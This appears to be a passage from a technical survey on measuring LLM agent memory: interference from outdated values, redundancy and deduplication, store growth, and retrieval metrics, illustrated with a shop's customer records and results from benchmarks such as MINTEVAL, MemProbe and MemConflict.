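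Wang and Sun saw more invented values as interference grew, but Chattaraj and Raj found that such values made up less than 1% of errors. Anyone who reports a rival share should therefore say exactly how they classified wrong answers.

### Why MINTEVAL seems to show the reverse

Agents did badly on questions about the past in MINTEVAL, although they should do well if models remember the first value best. The benchmark, by Lee and colleagues, has 15,600 questions about four kinds of history, which contain 86 updates on average. "Simple" questions are meant to ask for the current value and "History" questions for an earlier one. The others ask the agent to order changes, count them or combine several facts. Average accuracy was 27.9% overall, 47.5% on "Simple" questions and 21.0% on "History" questions.

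The gap between current and earlier values varies with the material. These are averages over six systems, all with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writing the answers:

| History | Current value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| Very short stories | 71% | 31% |
| Wikipedia articles | 36% | 23% |
| GitHub projects | 73% | 23% |
| Simulated chats | 9% | 7% |

Memory systems probably cause some of the gap by discarding old values, but the gap also appears without a memory system. The model could read each of the short stories in full, and it still got 57% of the current values right and only 16% of the earlier ones.

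The wording of the questions explains more. Chattaraj and Raj asked for the first value, which is always at the start of the stream and has no competing values before it. MINTEVAL's History questions count backwards from the end. One asks where Daniel was "for the sixteenth most recent time", and another asks about an article 42 edits before the latest version. The correct value has competing values before and after it, and the model has to count to find it. A wrong answer may therefore come from a counting error or from a mixture of proactive and retroactive interference.

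The questions about current values are also easier than PI-LLM's. In PI-LLM, the latest value appears once, after up to 399 earlier ones. In a Wikipedia history, every revision is a full copy of the article, so a fact that nobody has edited recently appears with the same value in many revisions. Some of the questions labeled Simple aren't about the current value, such as one about the year an article first mentioned a tour's choreographer.

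The two results are compatible. The 39-model comparison is better evidence on which direction of interference is stronger, because it changes only the question. MINTEVAL is better evidence that agents struggle to reconstruct a particular past version. To connect the two, someone would have to ask for the first, middle and latest values from the same history. Hanna's entries in the shop's test history can't be used for this, because her previous address is also her first. A customer who has moved at least twice would be a better test.

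Lee and colleagues' experiment with dates supports this explanation. On the short stories, accuracy fell sharply as the questions reached further back. When they put a date and time on every fact and in every question, most of the decline disappeared, both with the full story in context and with a search. They conclude that dates reduce interference by making similar facts easier to tell apart. But the dates also removed the need to count back, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, an agent that stores a date with each entry should be better at answering a question about "March" than one about "two addresses ago".

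Lee and colleagues also inserted one, three or five distracting sentences between the facts of the stories. Accuracy generally fell as they added more. Surprisingly, sentences from novels harmed the search more than sentences in the style of the stories. This doesn't show that similar entries are harmless, because they had removed any distractor with the same subject and object as a real fact to keep the right answers from changing. The remaining sentences were therefore closer to neutral additions than to rivals.

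Questions asked immediately after a fact changed give better evidence of interference. Accuracy dropped from 62% to 30% with an ordinary search, from 80% to 61% with a memory system called Mem-α, and from 96% to 87% with the full story in context. Proactive interference therefore occurs in MINTEVAL too, even though average accuracy is higher on its questions about current values.

The overall figure of 27.9% depends as much on the answering model as on memory. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a context window of 65,000 tokens, shorter than the average history in three of the four collections. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a window of a million tokens, got more than 80% of the current and earlier values right when it received the whole history. Adding a memory system or search made Gemini less accurate, probably because much of the evidence never reached it. When Lee and colleagues checked four systems on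 the Wikipedia questions, the text that reached the answering model contained the necessary evidence only 58% of the time.

### Holding on and letting go

An agent can avoid proactive interference by always accepting the newest value, but then any passing remark can replace a correct entry. Psychologists and computer scientists call the two abilities plasticity, which means accepting valid changes, and stability, which means keeping what is still true. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* measures both with a test called MemProbe:

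plasticity = correct answers ÷ probes in episodes with a valid update

stability = correct answers ÷ probes in episodes where the old value should stay

MemProbe has 56 episodes with four probes each, divided equally among four experiments from psychology. In the interference experiment, the agent learns a fact and then sees a competing value, which may or may not be a valid update. The misinformation experiment introduces a false value from an unreliable source. Another experiment tests whether a fact the user has confirmed many times is harder to replace than one mentioned once. The last experiment reminds the agent of an old fact just before new evidence arrives, because in people, recalling a memory can make it easier to change.

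| System | Overall | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 88.4% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 28.6% | 54.5% |

Cognee was better at keeping old values than at accepting new ones, and A-Mem was slightly better at accepting new ones. LangMem and Graphiti score almost the same in all three columns, but Graphiti was better at recalling previous values (96% correct, against 68% for LangMem) and LangMem was better at recalling current ones (80%, against 66%). This difference doesn't show in the stability and plasticity scores because each of them mixes questions about current values, previous values, sources and dates. For the shop, LangMem would be the better choice for printing labels and Graphiti for tracing an old parcel.

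Across the six systems, scores on any two of the four experiments correlated at 0.85 or more. A system that did well on one therefore tended to do well on the others, so the four together add less information than four independent experiments would. Comparing scores by kind of question was more informative, because correlations between kinds were as low as 0.43.

A model that read the whole episode scored 82% on interference, its lowest score in the four experiments, and 89% overall. But each experiment has only 14 episodes, and the experiments' order of difficulty didn't fully hold up in a second set of 40 episodes with new facts, where A-Mem scored 97.5% on interference and did worst on misinformation. A-Mem still came first overall and Mem0 last, so the broad ranking of systems seems more reliable than the ranking of experiments.

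### Measuring interference without an answer key

All of these tests need to know the right answer, which a shop often doesn't. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, proposes a definition that avoids this: interference is the expected difference between the agent's behavior before and after a memory update. In symbols,

interference = E[ D( π(· | *q*, *M*), π(· | *q*, *M*′) ) ]

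Here π gives the probability of each possible response to a query *q*, *M* and *M*′ are the memory before and after the update, D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over queries.

The shop could do this with two copies of the agent's memory, one from before the agent saved Hanna's new address and one from after. Using each copy in turn, it would ask the agent for the addresses of 1,000 other customers, none of whom had moved. Suppose 12 answers differ. Because a model's answers sometimes vary anyway, the shop would then ask the same questions twice using only the older copy. If 4 answers differ there, the update probably caused about 8 unwanted changes.

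Somebody still has to decide which answers should stay the same. If the questions included Hanna's own address, the measure would count a successful update as interference. It also can't detect answers that were wrong all along, and an agent that never updated its memory would get a perfect score. The shop should therefore use this measure mainly to check whether routine updates have side effects, alongside a few probes with known answers.

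Inhar uses the definition to argue for dividing memory into separate modules. If the search reliably sends each query to the same modules before and after an update, the update can affect only the queries that retrieve a module it changed. In a store with one module per customer, recording Hanna's move would not affect answers about Omar Haddad's orders. With a single summary that the model rewrites after every session, any update could change any answer.

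The shop's search logs can also show which entries to examine first. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) splits the risk from an entry *m* into two parts:

risk(*m*) = P(*m* retrieved) × P(*m* doesn't answer the query, given that it was retrieved)

The logs record how often the search returns each entry, so measuring this frequency requires no labels. But an entry may come up often because it is useful, so frequency alone can mislead. The risk is the frequency multiplied by the entry's failure rate, which is the share of those queries it fails to answer. An entry returned for 20% of queries with a 10% failure rate has a risk of 2%. An entry returned for only 5% of queries with an 80% failure rate has a risk of 4%, so the second entry deserves attention first. Estimating the failure rate requires someone to judge a sample of the results.

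### Sleep as a repair

Sleep appears to protect people's memories from interference. According to one theory, the brain weakens its connections overall during sleep while replaying and strengthening the memories worth keeping. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) describes SleepGate, a system that imitates this process inside a language model. SleepGate works on the model's cache, which holds the numbers the model has computed for each token in its context, rather than on an external memory store.

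From time to time, SleepGate pauses for a "sleep" cycle. One component flags cached items that a later item seems to replace. A second, small network gives every item a retention score *r* between 0 and 1. SleepGate then adds the following term to the attention score that determines how much weight the model gives the item:

bias = 5 × ln *r*

An item with *r* = 1 keeps its normal weight. At *r* = 0.01 the bias is about −23, which reduces the item's weight to practically zero without deleting the item. The full design also merges related items into summaries, but the version Xie tested skips that step, so the results concern the suppression of old values and not consolidation in the strict sense.

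Xie trained a tiny model of 793,000 parameters on artificial streams like those in PI-LLM:

| Values given for the key | Correct with SleepGate | Old value given with SleepGate | Correct with ordinary cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The first row undermines the comparison. With only one value, there is no older value to interfere, yet the model with an ordinary cache was right just 8% of the time. That model hadn't learned the basic task, so its failures in the rows below are weak evidence of interference. SleepGate also had extra training, with labels showing which values were out of date.

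Xie argues mathematically that SleepGate's accuracy shouldn't depend on the number of updates if the system identifies old items reliably enough. But in the experiment, accuracy fell from 97.0% at 10 values to 16.5% at 30, and most of the wrong answers were old values. The method may work for a handful of updates, but Xie hasn't yet tested it on a full-sized model or on ordinary text.

Merging entries in a real memory store can also create new interference. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent worked through 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based game of simulated science experiments. One version wrote separate notes for each task, and another kept merging its notes from all the tasks so far. The merging version finished 203 points behind. A language model used as a judge found about five times as many overgeneralized entries in the merged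 notes, because repeated rewriting had removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Overgeneralized lessons also misled an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, where tasks that only require putting an object somewhere resemble tasks that require cleaning it first. A shop considering such a repair should run the same rival test on the store before and after the repair, and include questions about facts that the repair had no reason to change.

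## Measuring redundancy and the growth of the store

Merging entries can damage a store, but keeping every copy has drawbacks too. To decide whether to merge, a tester needs to know how many entries are copies and whether those copies help the agent.

### Counting copies

If each entry states one fact, redundancy is the share of entries that add nothing new:

redundancy = 1 − distinct facts ÷ entries

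A store with 1,000 entries that state 640 distinct facts is 36% redundant. The formula also works for search results. If the agent retrieves five entries and three of them state the same fact, the results contain three distinct facts and are 40% redundant.

The two figures can differ widely because a query that matches one copy usually matches the others. If a store of 1,000 entries holds ten copies of Hanna's address and no other duplicates, the store is 0.9% redundant. But when the agent looks up her address, the copies can fill all five places in the results, which makes the results 80% redundant.

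*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) defines redundancy differently for collections of documents, as the share of facts that also appear in another passage. By that definition, the store with 640 distinct facts could score anything from 36.1%, if one fact had 361 copies, to 72%, if 360 facts had two copies each. Redundancy figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

Average similarity is a poor substitute for either. In Cho and Lee's collections, US legal code had a higher average similarity than company financial reports (40.7% against 35.1%) but much lower redundancy (25.1% against 63.2%), because laws resemble one another without repeating the same facts.

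### Detecting duplicates

The simplest test for redundancy is a text match, which finds entries with identical wording. With an embedding threshold, two entries count as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a set value. A mutual entailment test uses a model to check whether each entry follows from the other. If only one does, the other entry is more detailed and already contains its information.

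These are the results one would expect for four pairs in the shop's store:

| Pair of entries | Duplicates? | Text match | Embedding threshold | Mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane / Deliveries for Hanna Lind go to 14 Mill Lane | yes | misses them | probably finds them | finds them |
| Hanna Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane / Jonas Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane | no | keeps both | may merge them | keeps both |
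| Omar Haddad returned a kettle on 3 May / Omar Haddad returned a kettle on 8 May | no | keeps both | may merge them | keeps both |
| Omar Haddad returned a kettle (saved on 3 May) / Omar Haddad returned a kettle (saved on 8 May, after a second return) | no | merges them | merges them | merges them |

All three tests fail on the last pair because the date is stored outside the text. A safe test has to compare owners and dates as well as wording. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) does part of this for agents that share knowledge. Its software gives each claim a key that includes its scope, such as a legal jurisdiction, so an exact match can't pair claims from different jurisdictions. It also uses embeddings and entailment, and its false-merge rate was 1.3% on the pairs it judged. If that rate held, it would wrongly merge 26 of 2,000 pairs of distinct facts.

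No single threshold avoids both kinds of error. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) describes two wordings of a rule about restating a quantity and its unit before answering. Their similarity was 0.87, so a threshold of 0.90 kept them as separate entries. This split the evidence that the rule worked, neither entry scored high enough to be selected, and the agent lost a useful rule. A lower threshold would have merged them, but it would also merge more entries like Hanna's and Jonas's.

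Some software still relies on thresholds alone. The system in *Entity-Collision* (2026) filters out new entries at a similarity threshold of 0.92, and when two stored entries have a similarity above 0.95, it suppresses one of them. By contrast, *AutoViewMem* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 only to propose candidates, and a language model then decides whether to merge them.

### Why copies accumulate

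Agents create many duplicates by adding an entry when they should revise one. In MINTEVAL, Lee and colleagues counted the operations of two memory systems whose models had been trained to manage a store:

| System | Insertions | Modifications |
|---|---|---|
| AtomMem | 87.6% | 3.7% |
| Mem-α | 65.9% | 34.1% |

Mem-α's figures add up to 100%, so it deleted almost nothing. Both systems favored insertion in all four collections, including the Wikipedia and GitHub histories, where the input is mostly revisions of earlier material. Lee and colleagues suggest that the systems fail to recognize implicit changes as updates, and that they process text in chunks too large for small edits. WorldMemArena's update scores, all slightly above 50%, would also be consistent with stores that mostly add new entries.

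But an insertion isn't necessarily a duplicate. A revision can contain new facts, and an agent that keeps old values for questions about the past has to insert new ones beside them. The insertion share is therefore a warning sign, and a tester should also report how many insertions repeat something already in the store:

repeat rate = insertions that add no new fact ÷ all insertions

Other copies come from the way software saves its records. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examines a collection in which every item extracted from a patient's history included the full history. Storing each history once and linking the items to it would remove those copies without losing anything. The collection also contained identical text that a model had generated for different patients, and removing those repeats would discard entries that belong to separate people.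 Similarly, if Hanna and Omar both prefer email, the shop needs an entry for each of them.

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured repetition in the checkpoints and logs that agent software leaves on disk. Some programs save the whole history again at every step. If each step adds one unit of text, *T* steps leave

1 + 2 + … + *T* = *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

units on disk, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the storage. In one test, an agent that read the same 2-kilobyte file 200 times left 323 megabytes.

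Such copies are easy to miss. A comparison of the raw files from one program, LangGraph, suggested almost no repetition (a factor of 1.01), but the records inside its database contained each piece of content about 12 times on average. Storing each piece only once shrank the different programs' files by factors of 4.8 to 32.7, and the full histories could be recovered as well as before. This measure counts repeated bytes, so it would not detect the same address worded in two different ways.

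### What growth costs

Disk space is rarely the main expense. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems as one user's history grew from 64,000 to about a million tokens. At the full length, the largest store was about nine times the size of the smallest. HippoRAG v2, which keeps several indexes of the same material, used about 62 megabytes, and Mem0 used about 12. None of the systems removed old material by default.

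The work needed to save entries grew more steeply in Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX, where a model checks the existing store before saving. As the store grows, each new entry requires more checking, so the total work rises faster than the length of the history. Search time hardly changed.

A larger store can also make the right entry harder to find, depending on what the extra entries contain. In *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, adding text on unrelated topics never lowered a keyword search's score by more than 2.0 points, but adding more and more copies of a conversation's own content increased the loss from 2.0 points to 6.3. If the scoring accepted only the original passage, part of that loss is an artifact, because a copy would be just as useful to the agent. Cho and Lee avoid this problem by accepting any passage that states the required fact.

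Growth is most dangerous for an agent that puts its whole store in the prompt. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran such an agent through 5,000 crafting tasks and regularly tested it on 50 others. It succeeded on two to four of the 50 (4–8%) up to task 2,000 and on none from task 2,250 onward. Between those two points, its memory grew from 258,952 to 291,064 tokens and passed the model's limit of 272,000. Extending a straight line through the first two measurements of memory size puts the crossing at task 2,055, close to the actual point of about 2,100. The drop in successes was small, but the error logs record the model rejecting the oversized prompts.

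Counting entries alone could miss this risk. In *MemAudit* (2026), the median user's store had 190 entries with Mem0 and 458 with a system called memt. The memt entries were also about five times as long, so the store held roughly 12 times as much text. For most users, that was too much for the model to read at once.

### Redundancy as an early warning

If copies gradually crowd out useful entries, redundancy should rise before accuracy falls. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 805 saved stores from 13 memory methods, released with *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 14 statistics in advance, including average similarity and the share of entries with a very similar neighbor.

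None of the statistics gave a statistically significant early warning in the main analysis. Average similarity typically changed at the same time as accuracy. The test was weak, though, because for any one statistic the researchers could locate both its change and the change in accuracy in at most 18 series of stores.

A second analysis used the first checkpoint after peak accuracy as its reference point. The share of entries with a neighbor above 0.95 similarity typically rose 94 tasks before that checkpoint, but the number of entries also rose 50 tasks before it. The similarity measures did not consistently predict trouble better than the number of entries did. When Gupta and colleagues applied prediction models trained on these stores to the crafting agents, 56.9% of the predictions for stable, size-limited stores were false alarms.

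These results are evidence against using similarity as a warning sign. We can infer less from them about repeated facts, because two entries can be very similar and still state different facts.

### When repetition helps

A second entry could help by corroborating the first. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the models could not know the answers from training. They gave small models up to five documents that each supported the right answer. Exact copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve correctness, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved it by 17–47%.

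The gain probably doesn't come from independent confirmation, since all the documents were synthetic. A different account may present the fact in a way that is easier for the model to use. The documents were also about 500 words long, so the result may not apply to one-line entries about addresses.

Copies can have more influence when the evidence conflicts. Ross and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which repetition from a single source swayed models as strongly as agreement among several sources. Three copies of Mill Lane might therefore outweigh one entry for Station Road, even if all three came from the same message. A courier's report that Hanna received a parcel at Station Road would corroborate that entry because it comes from a different source. An agent that merges the two Station Road entries should keep a list of their sources so that it can still tell corroboration from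 repetition.

A second entry about the same fact can also make that fact easier to find. "Hanna has moved, send parcels to 9 Station Road" and "The customer with the lamp order lives at 9 Station Road" match different searches. Deleting the second leaves the address in the store, but a search for the lamp order may no longer find it.

### What deduplication can lose

SimpleMem condenses text into short entries and instructs its model to avoid repetition. It averaged 30.3% on MINTEVAL, with 67.7% on the short stories and 12.7% on the Wikipedia histories. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results to compression and deduplication. Successive versions of an article are nearly identical, and the questions are about the small differences between them. SimpleMem also failed to record which version a fact came from, so the agent had little chance of finding the contents of "Revision 53".

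This explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't rerun SimpleMem with deduplication turned off. Compression alone could have caused many of the errors, because the system reduced about 184,000 characters of revisions to five to ten entries, as many as it would make from 4,400 characters of chat. The scores also only partly fit the explanation. On GitHub histories, SimpleMem got 83.0% of the current values right and 13.1% of the earlier ones, as one would expect if it had lost track of versions. On Wikipedia, however, it did worse on current values (7.2%) than on earlier ones (20.4%).

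*MemSIF* (2026) offers a direct measure of such losses:

detail loss = needed facts no longer recoverable ÷ all needed facts

For the shop, the needed facts should include owners, dates and sources, or the measure would miss exactly what deduplication tends to remove.

Some systems are designed to prevent these losses. *MemCode* (2026) does not merge entries from different speakers or groups of entries in which the number of events matters, and it links each merged fact to the original entries. This would preserve both of Omar's kettle returns, provided the software identifies them as separate events.

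### A removal test

The surest way to find out whether a copy is useful is to remove it and see what changes. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *MemRefine*, did this for whole stores. Their software finds the most similar pair of entries, and a language model decides whether to delete one, merge them or keep both. It repeats this until the store is small enough or no suitable pairs remain. The scores below measure how many words the agent's LoCoMo answers share with the key, from 0 to 1:

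| Share of store kept | Simplified A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.401 | 0.283 |
| 70% | 0.401 | 0.289 |
| 50% | 0.390 | 0.276 |
| 30% | 0.363 | 0.251 |

Removing 30% of the store did no measurable harm. That doesn't mean 30% was redundant, because the model was also told to delete greetings and small talk, and losing a fact that no test question covers doesn't affect the score. Rules based on fixed similarity thresholds did about as well as the model when the store could stay large, but worse when it had to shrink a lot.

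The shop could test individual copies. For each group of suspected duplicates, it would make a copy of the store, remove one entry, and repeat the same probes on both versions:

value of an entry = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

The probes should include several ways of asking for the fact, as well as questions about when the agent learned it and from whom. A positive value means the entry is useful, perhaps as a second route to the fact, while a negative value means it does harm, for example by crowding out something else. The shop should also remove unrelated entries in a control run, since any change to the memory store can alter a few answers.

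Entries need to be tested and deleted one at a time. If the store has three identical copies of an address, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each copy appears worthless. Deleting all three on that evidence would lose the address. The shop should therefore delete one copy, then test the remaining two again.

### What the benchmarks leave out

HaluMem, WorldMemArena and MINTEVAL don't include a redundancy score. In WorldMemArena, Liu and colleagues label each new entry as correct, hallucinated or irrelevant, so a third copy of a true fact would presumably count as correct. But their ranking score indirectly penalizes some repetition, because a repeated fact earns no credit and can push a needed fact further down the ranking.

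Cho and Lee score redundancy in documents, Yu and colleagues score it in disk files, and *MEMTRACK* (2025) reports the share of an agent's tool calls that look up information it has already retrieved. The closest measure for memory stores is Gupta and colleagues' share of entries with a very similar neighbor, but it would count Hanna's and Jonas's addresses as near-duplicates if their embeddings were close enough. *Harness the Memory* reports a compression ratio, the number of tokens read divided by the number stored, which doesn't distinguish removing copies from losing facts.

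A usable measure would define a fact by its owner and date as well as its content. People would have to check the duplicate detector on difficult pairs, such as two returns by the same customer, and report missed duplicates separately from false merges. Comparing every pair is impractical, since 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs, but a sample is enough. For each sampled entry *i*, the tester counts the entries in the whole store that state the same fact, including *i* itself. If that number is *cᵢ*, then

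estimated redundancy = 1 − average of 1/*cᵢ*

This works because the *c* copies of a fact each contribute 1/*c*, which adds up to one distinct fact. If 70 of 100 sampled entries are unique and 30 have one other copy in the store, the average is 0.85 and the estimated redundancy is 15%. The tester should report memory recall alongside redundancy, because an agent can also reduce redundancy by failing to save things.

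## Measuring whether the right entry is retrieved

How an agent searches its memory can affect accuracy more than how it writes entries. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested three ways of writing entries in combination with three ways of searching them on the LoCoMo benchmark. Average accuracy ranged from 57% to 77% depending on the search method, but differed by only 3–8 points between writing methods.

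### Four measures on one search

Suppose Hanna orders the lamp, and the shop's agent has to print a label and tell her when the parcel ships. It needs two entries, her new address and her preference for email. The search returns these five:

| Rank | Entry | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hanna Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane | no |
| 2 | Hanna Lind prefers email to phone calls | yes |
| 3 | Hanna has moved, send parcels to 9 Station Road | yes |
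| 4 | Jonas Lind's delivery address is 22 Quay Street | no |
| 5 | Hanna Lind ordered a rug | no |

Four measures are in common use:

precision at k = needed entries in the top k ÷ k

recall at k = needed entries in the top k ÷ all needed entries

hit at k = 1 if the top k include a needed entry, otherwise 0

rank score = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), or 0 if the entry is not in the top k

| k | Precision | Recall | Hit | Rank score of the new address |
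|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

The rank score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A tester averages each measure over many questions.

At k = 2 the search scores a hit, although the agent still doesn't have the address. *EvalMem* avoids this by counting a hit only when the results contain every fact the question needs. If a question needs only one entry, hit at k and recall at k are the same.

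### Why relevance is the wrong standard

The scores above depend on which entries count as needed. Evaluations of search engines traditionally count any result that is relevant to the query. The Mill Lane entry meets that standard because it is about Hanna's delivery address. Counting it raises precision at 1 from 0% to 100%, even though the lamp still goes to the wrong house.

MemConflict, by Tao and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. The entry has to be up to date, true and applicable in the circumstances of the question. The Mill Lane entry is out of date. A prankster's message giving Hanna a false address would be on topic but untrue. "Leave parcels with the neighbor when I'm away" is true and current, but it doesn't apply when Hanna is at home.

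Even with this standard, a hit says nothing about the other entries in the results. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, therefore measure *clean retrieval*:

clean retrieval = prompts with the current value and no old value or namesake's value ÷ all prompts that have an answer

The test used 1,200 unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". A keyword search over all entries, old and new, put the current value in the prompt 99.7% of the time, but only 19.5% of the prompts were clean. When the same search covered only current entries, 87.3% were clean. The remaining errors came from people with the same first name.

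The test exaggerates how often this matters, because 80% of its facts were revised at least once. It also assumes the software knows which fact each update belongs to. When Deng and Sinchaisri made their own system attach 20% of updates to the wrong fact, its clean retrieval fell to 55%.

Murshed compared a store that kept old statements with one that overwrote them. Both ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions, so their rank scores were identical. But when the context showed no dates, the lower-ranked old statements reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 66 points and GLM-4.6's by almost 30. Hit at 5 was even slightly higher for the store that kept everything, because it never lacked the current value.

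Some wrong entries also do more harm than others. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5–9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were strongly rather than weakly distracting, even though precision, recall and rank were the same. They define a passage's distraction as the probability that a model shown only that passage answers the question instead of declining. Mill Lane is probably a strong distractor by that definition, because a model that saw only that entry would print it on the label.

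Their proposed score gives each result a usefulness *u*. This is the same probability of answering, with a plus sign if the passage contains the answer and a minus sign if it doesn't:

score = σ( (sum of positive *u* + ⅓ × sum of negative *u*) ÷ k ), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Suppose the right entry is among the top three results and has *u* = 0.9. The score is 0.57 if the other two results have *u* = −0.1, and 0.52 if they have *u* = −0.9. The score correlated up to 36% better with answer accuracy than traditional measures, but the tests used document collections, not agents' memories.

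The simpler measures may be enough when entries don't conflict. In a test in *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small model answered correctly 71–75% of the time whenever it received the needed fact, and adding nine irrelevant facts lowered its accuracy by only one point. Its accuracy was therefore roughly proportional to the hit rate.

### Three kinds of conflict

MemConflict tests retrieval where entries do conflict. It has 12 simulated users, each with about 52 sessions and 204,000 tokens of conversation spread over four years. A language model generated each life and its conversations, and people checked the dialogues. Each history contains three kinds of conflict:

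| Conflict | Example | Right answer | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| True update | The user changes jobs | the new value | 91 |
| False contradiction | The user's birthplace appears correctly, then later incorrectly | the original value | 17 |
| Preferences under different conditions | Coffee in the morning, milk in the evening | the condition that goes with the preference | 17 |

Each history also includes about 33 distractors, which are true facts about other people in the user's life. A question follows immediately after the session that completes a conflict. Tao and colleagues ran six memory systems, all with the same small model, and recorded both the answers and the top three entries retrieved. In the table, the first figure in each pair is hit at 3 and the second is the share of correct answers:

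| System | True updates | False contradictions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 52% / 36% | 36% / 26% | 81% / 71% |
| LangMem | 78% / 50% | 32% / 19% | 20% / 16% |
| Letta | 54% / 40% | 42% / 22% | 90% / 84% |
| MemOS | 55% / 38% | 57% / 44% | 89% / 84% |
| Mem0 | 20% / 12% | 29% / 19% | 82% / 77% |
| Memobase | 59% / 41% | 53% / 42% | 30% / 24% |

When each of the three kinds of conflict counts equally, MemOS has the highest average (55% correct) and LangMem the lowest (28%). Weighting by the number of questions keeps MemOS first but moves LangMem up to third, because it did best on true updates, which make up almost three quarters of the test. One of the researchers works for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS.

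The results on conditions need caution because the question names the preference and asks when it applies, so the search can match an exact word ("milk"). An agent more often has to do the reverse, such as working out which drink to order when it knows that it is evening.

### Right entry, wrong answer

LangMem had the right entry in its top three for 78% of the true updates but answered only 50% of those questions correctly. The difference between the two figures is

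hit at 3 − accuracy = share found but answered wrongly − share not found but answered correctly

The 29-point difference means that LangMem found the right entry but still answered wrongly on at least 29% of all questions, or 37% of those for which it found the entry. The true shares could be higher because some answers may be right by luck.

Dividing the difference by the hit rate gives a fairer comparison than the difference alone, which Tao and colleagues report. Mem0's difference is only 8 points, which makes it look reliable, but it found the right entry for just 20% of the updates, and even when it did, it answered at least 39% of the questions wrongly.

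A low rank explains only part of LangMem's problem. Its average rank score on updates was 0.71. Dividing that by its hit rate of 0.78 gives an average of 0.90 when the right entry was found. An entry in the top three scores 1, 0.63 or 0.5 depending on its position, so the right entry must have come first in 74–81% of those cases, or 58–63% of all update questions. LangMem therefore answered at least 8% of the questions wrong even with the right entry at the top of the list. Old values lower down could have caused this, as they did in Murshed's test, but Tao and colleagues don't report how often the results also included an old value.

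### Accepting updates and resisting false ones

LangMem scored 50% on true updates and 19% on false contradictions. These scores suggest a trade-off between plasticity and stability, the two abilities that MemProbe measures, since a system that readily accepts updates may accept false ones too. LangMem's search found the original value for only 32% of the contradicted facts, but it is unclear from the scores whether LangMem had overwritten the other values or ranked them too low.

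The trade-off doesn't hold for every system, however. Memobase scored about the same on both (41% and 42%), and Mem0 did badly on both. Across the six systems, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of 0.23, whereas a strict trade-off would make it strongly negative, but six systems are too few to settle the question. The test also has only about 200 questions on false contradictions, which is too few to distinguish MemOS's 44% from Memobase's 42%, although LangMem's gap of 30 points is far too large to be chance.

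A system could avoid the trade-off in MemConflict by considering whether a given kind of fact can change. The true updates concern things like jobs, health and place of residence, and the false contradictions concern facts that can't change, such as birthplace. A rule that accepts new jobs but not new birthplaces would do well on both. That rule would be less useful to the shop, because addresses change and a false message about one looks like a real one. To tell them apart, the agent would need to know who sent the message.

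The answer key for the false contradictions is also debatable. A user who gives a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier mistake, and the rules for generating the dialogues don't require any sign that the later statement is the false one. When asked directly, the systems rarely detected the contradictions. The best system detected 25%. Memobase detected only 7%, although it gave the right value 42% of the time, so it may often keep the original value without detecting the conflict.

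Preferring recent entries doesn't remove the problem. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out that sorting by date can push a relevant entry below a newer irrelevant one, and that a model told to prefer recent statements can still choose the wrong value. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a search that adds a separate validity score to the relevance score. The search is trained on pairs that match a valid entry with an outdated, conflicting or merely similar one, and it learns to rank the valid entry higher. Someone still has to label which entries are valid, so a tester should measure updates and false contradictions separately to see whether the search has learned to handle one but become worse at the other.

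### How many entries to retrieve

For a fixed ranking, hit at k and recall at k never fall as k grows. In MemConflict, raising k from 2 to 5 increased Letta's average hit rate from 52% to 73%. Memobase's average hardly changed, and its hit rate on preferences with conditions didn't change at all, which suggests that the missing entries were far down the ranking or not in the store. Tao and colleagues varied k only for the retrieval scores, so these figures don't show whether a larger k improved the answers.

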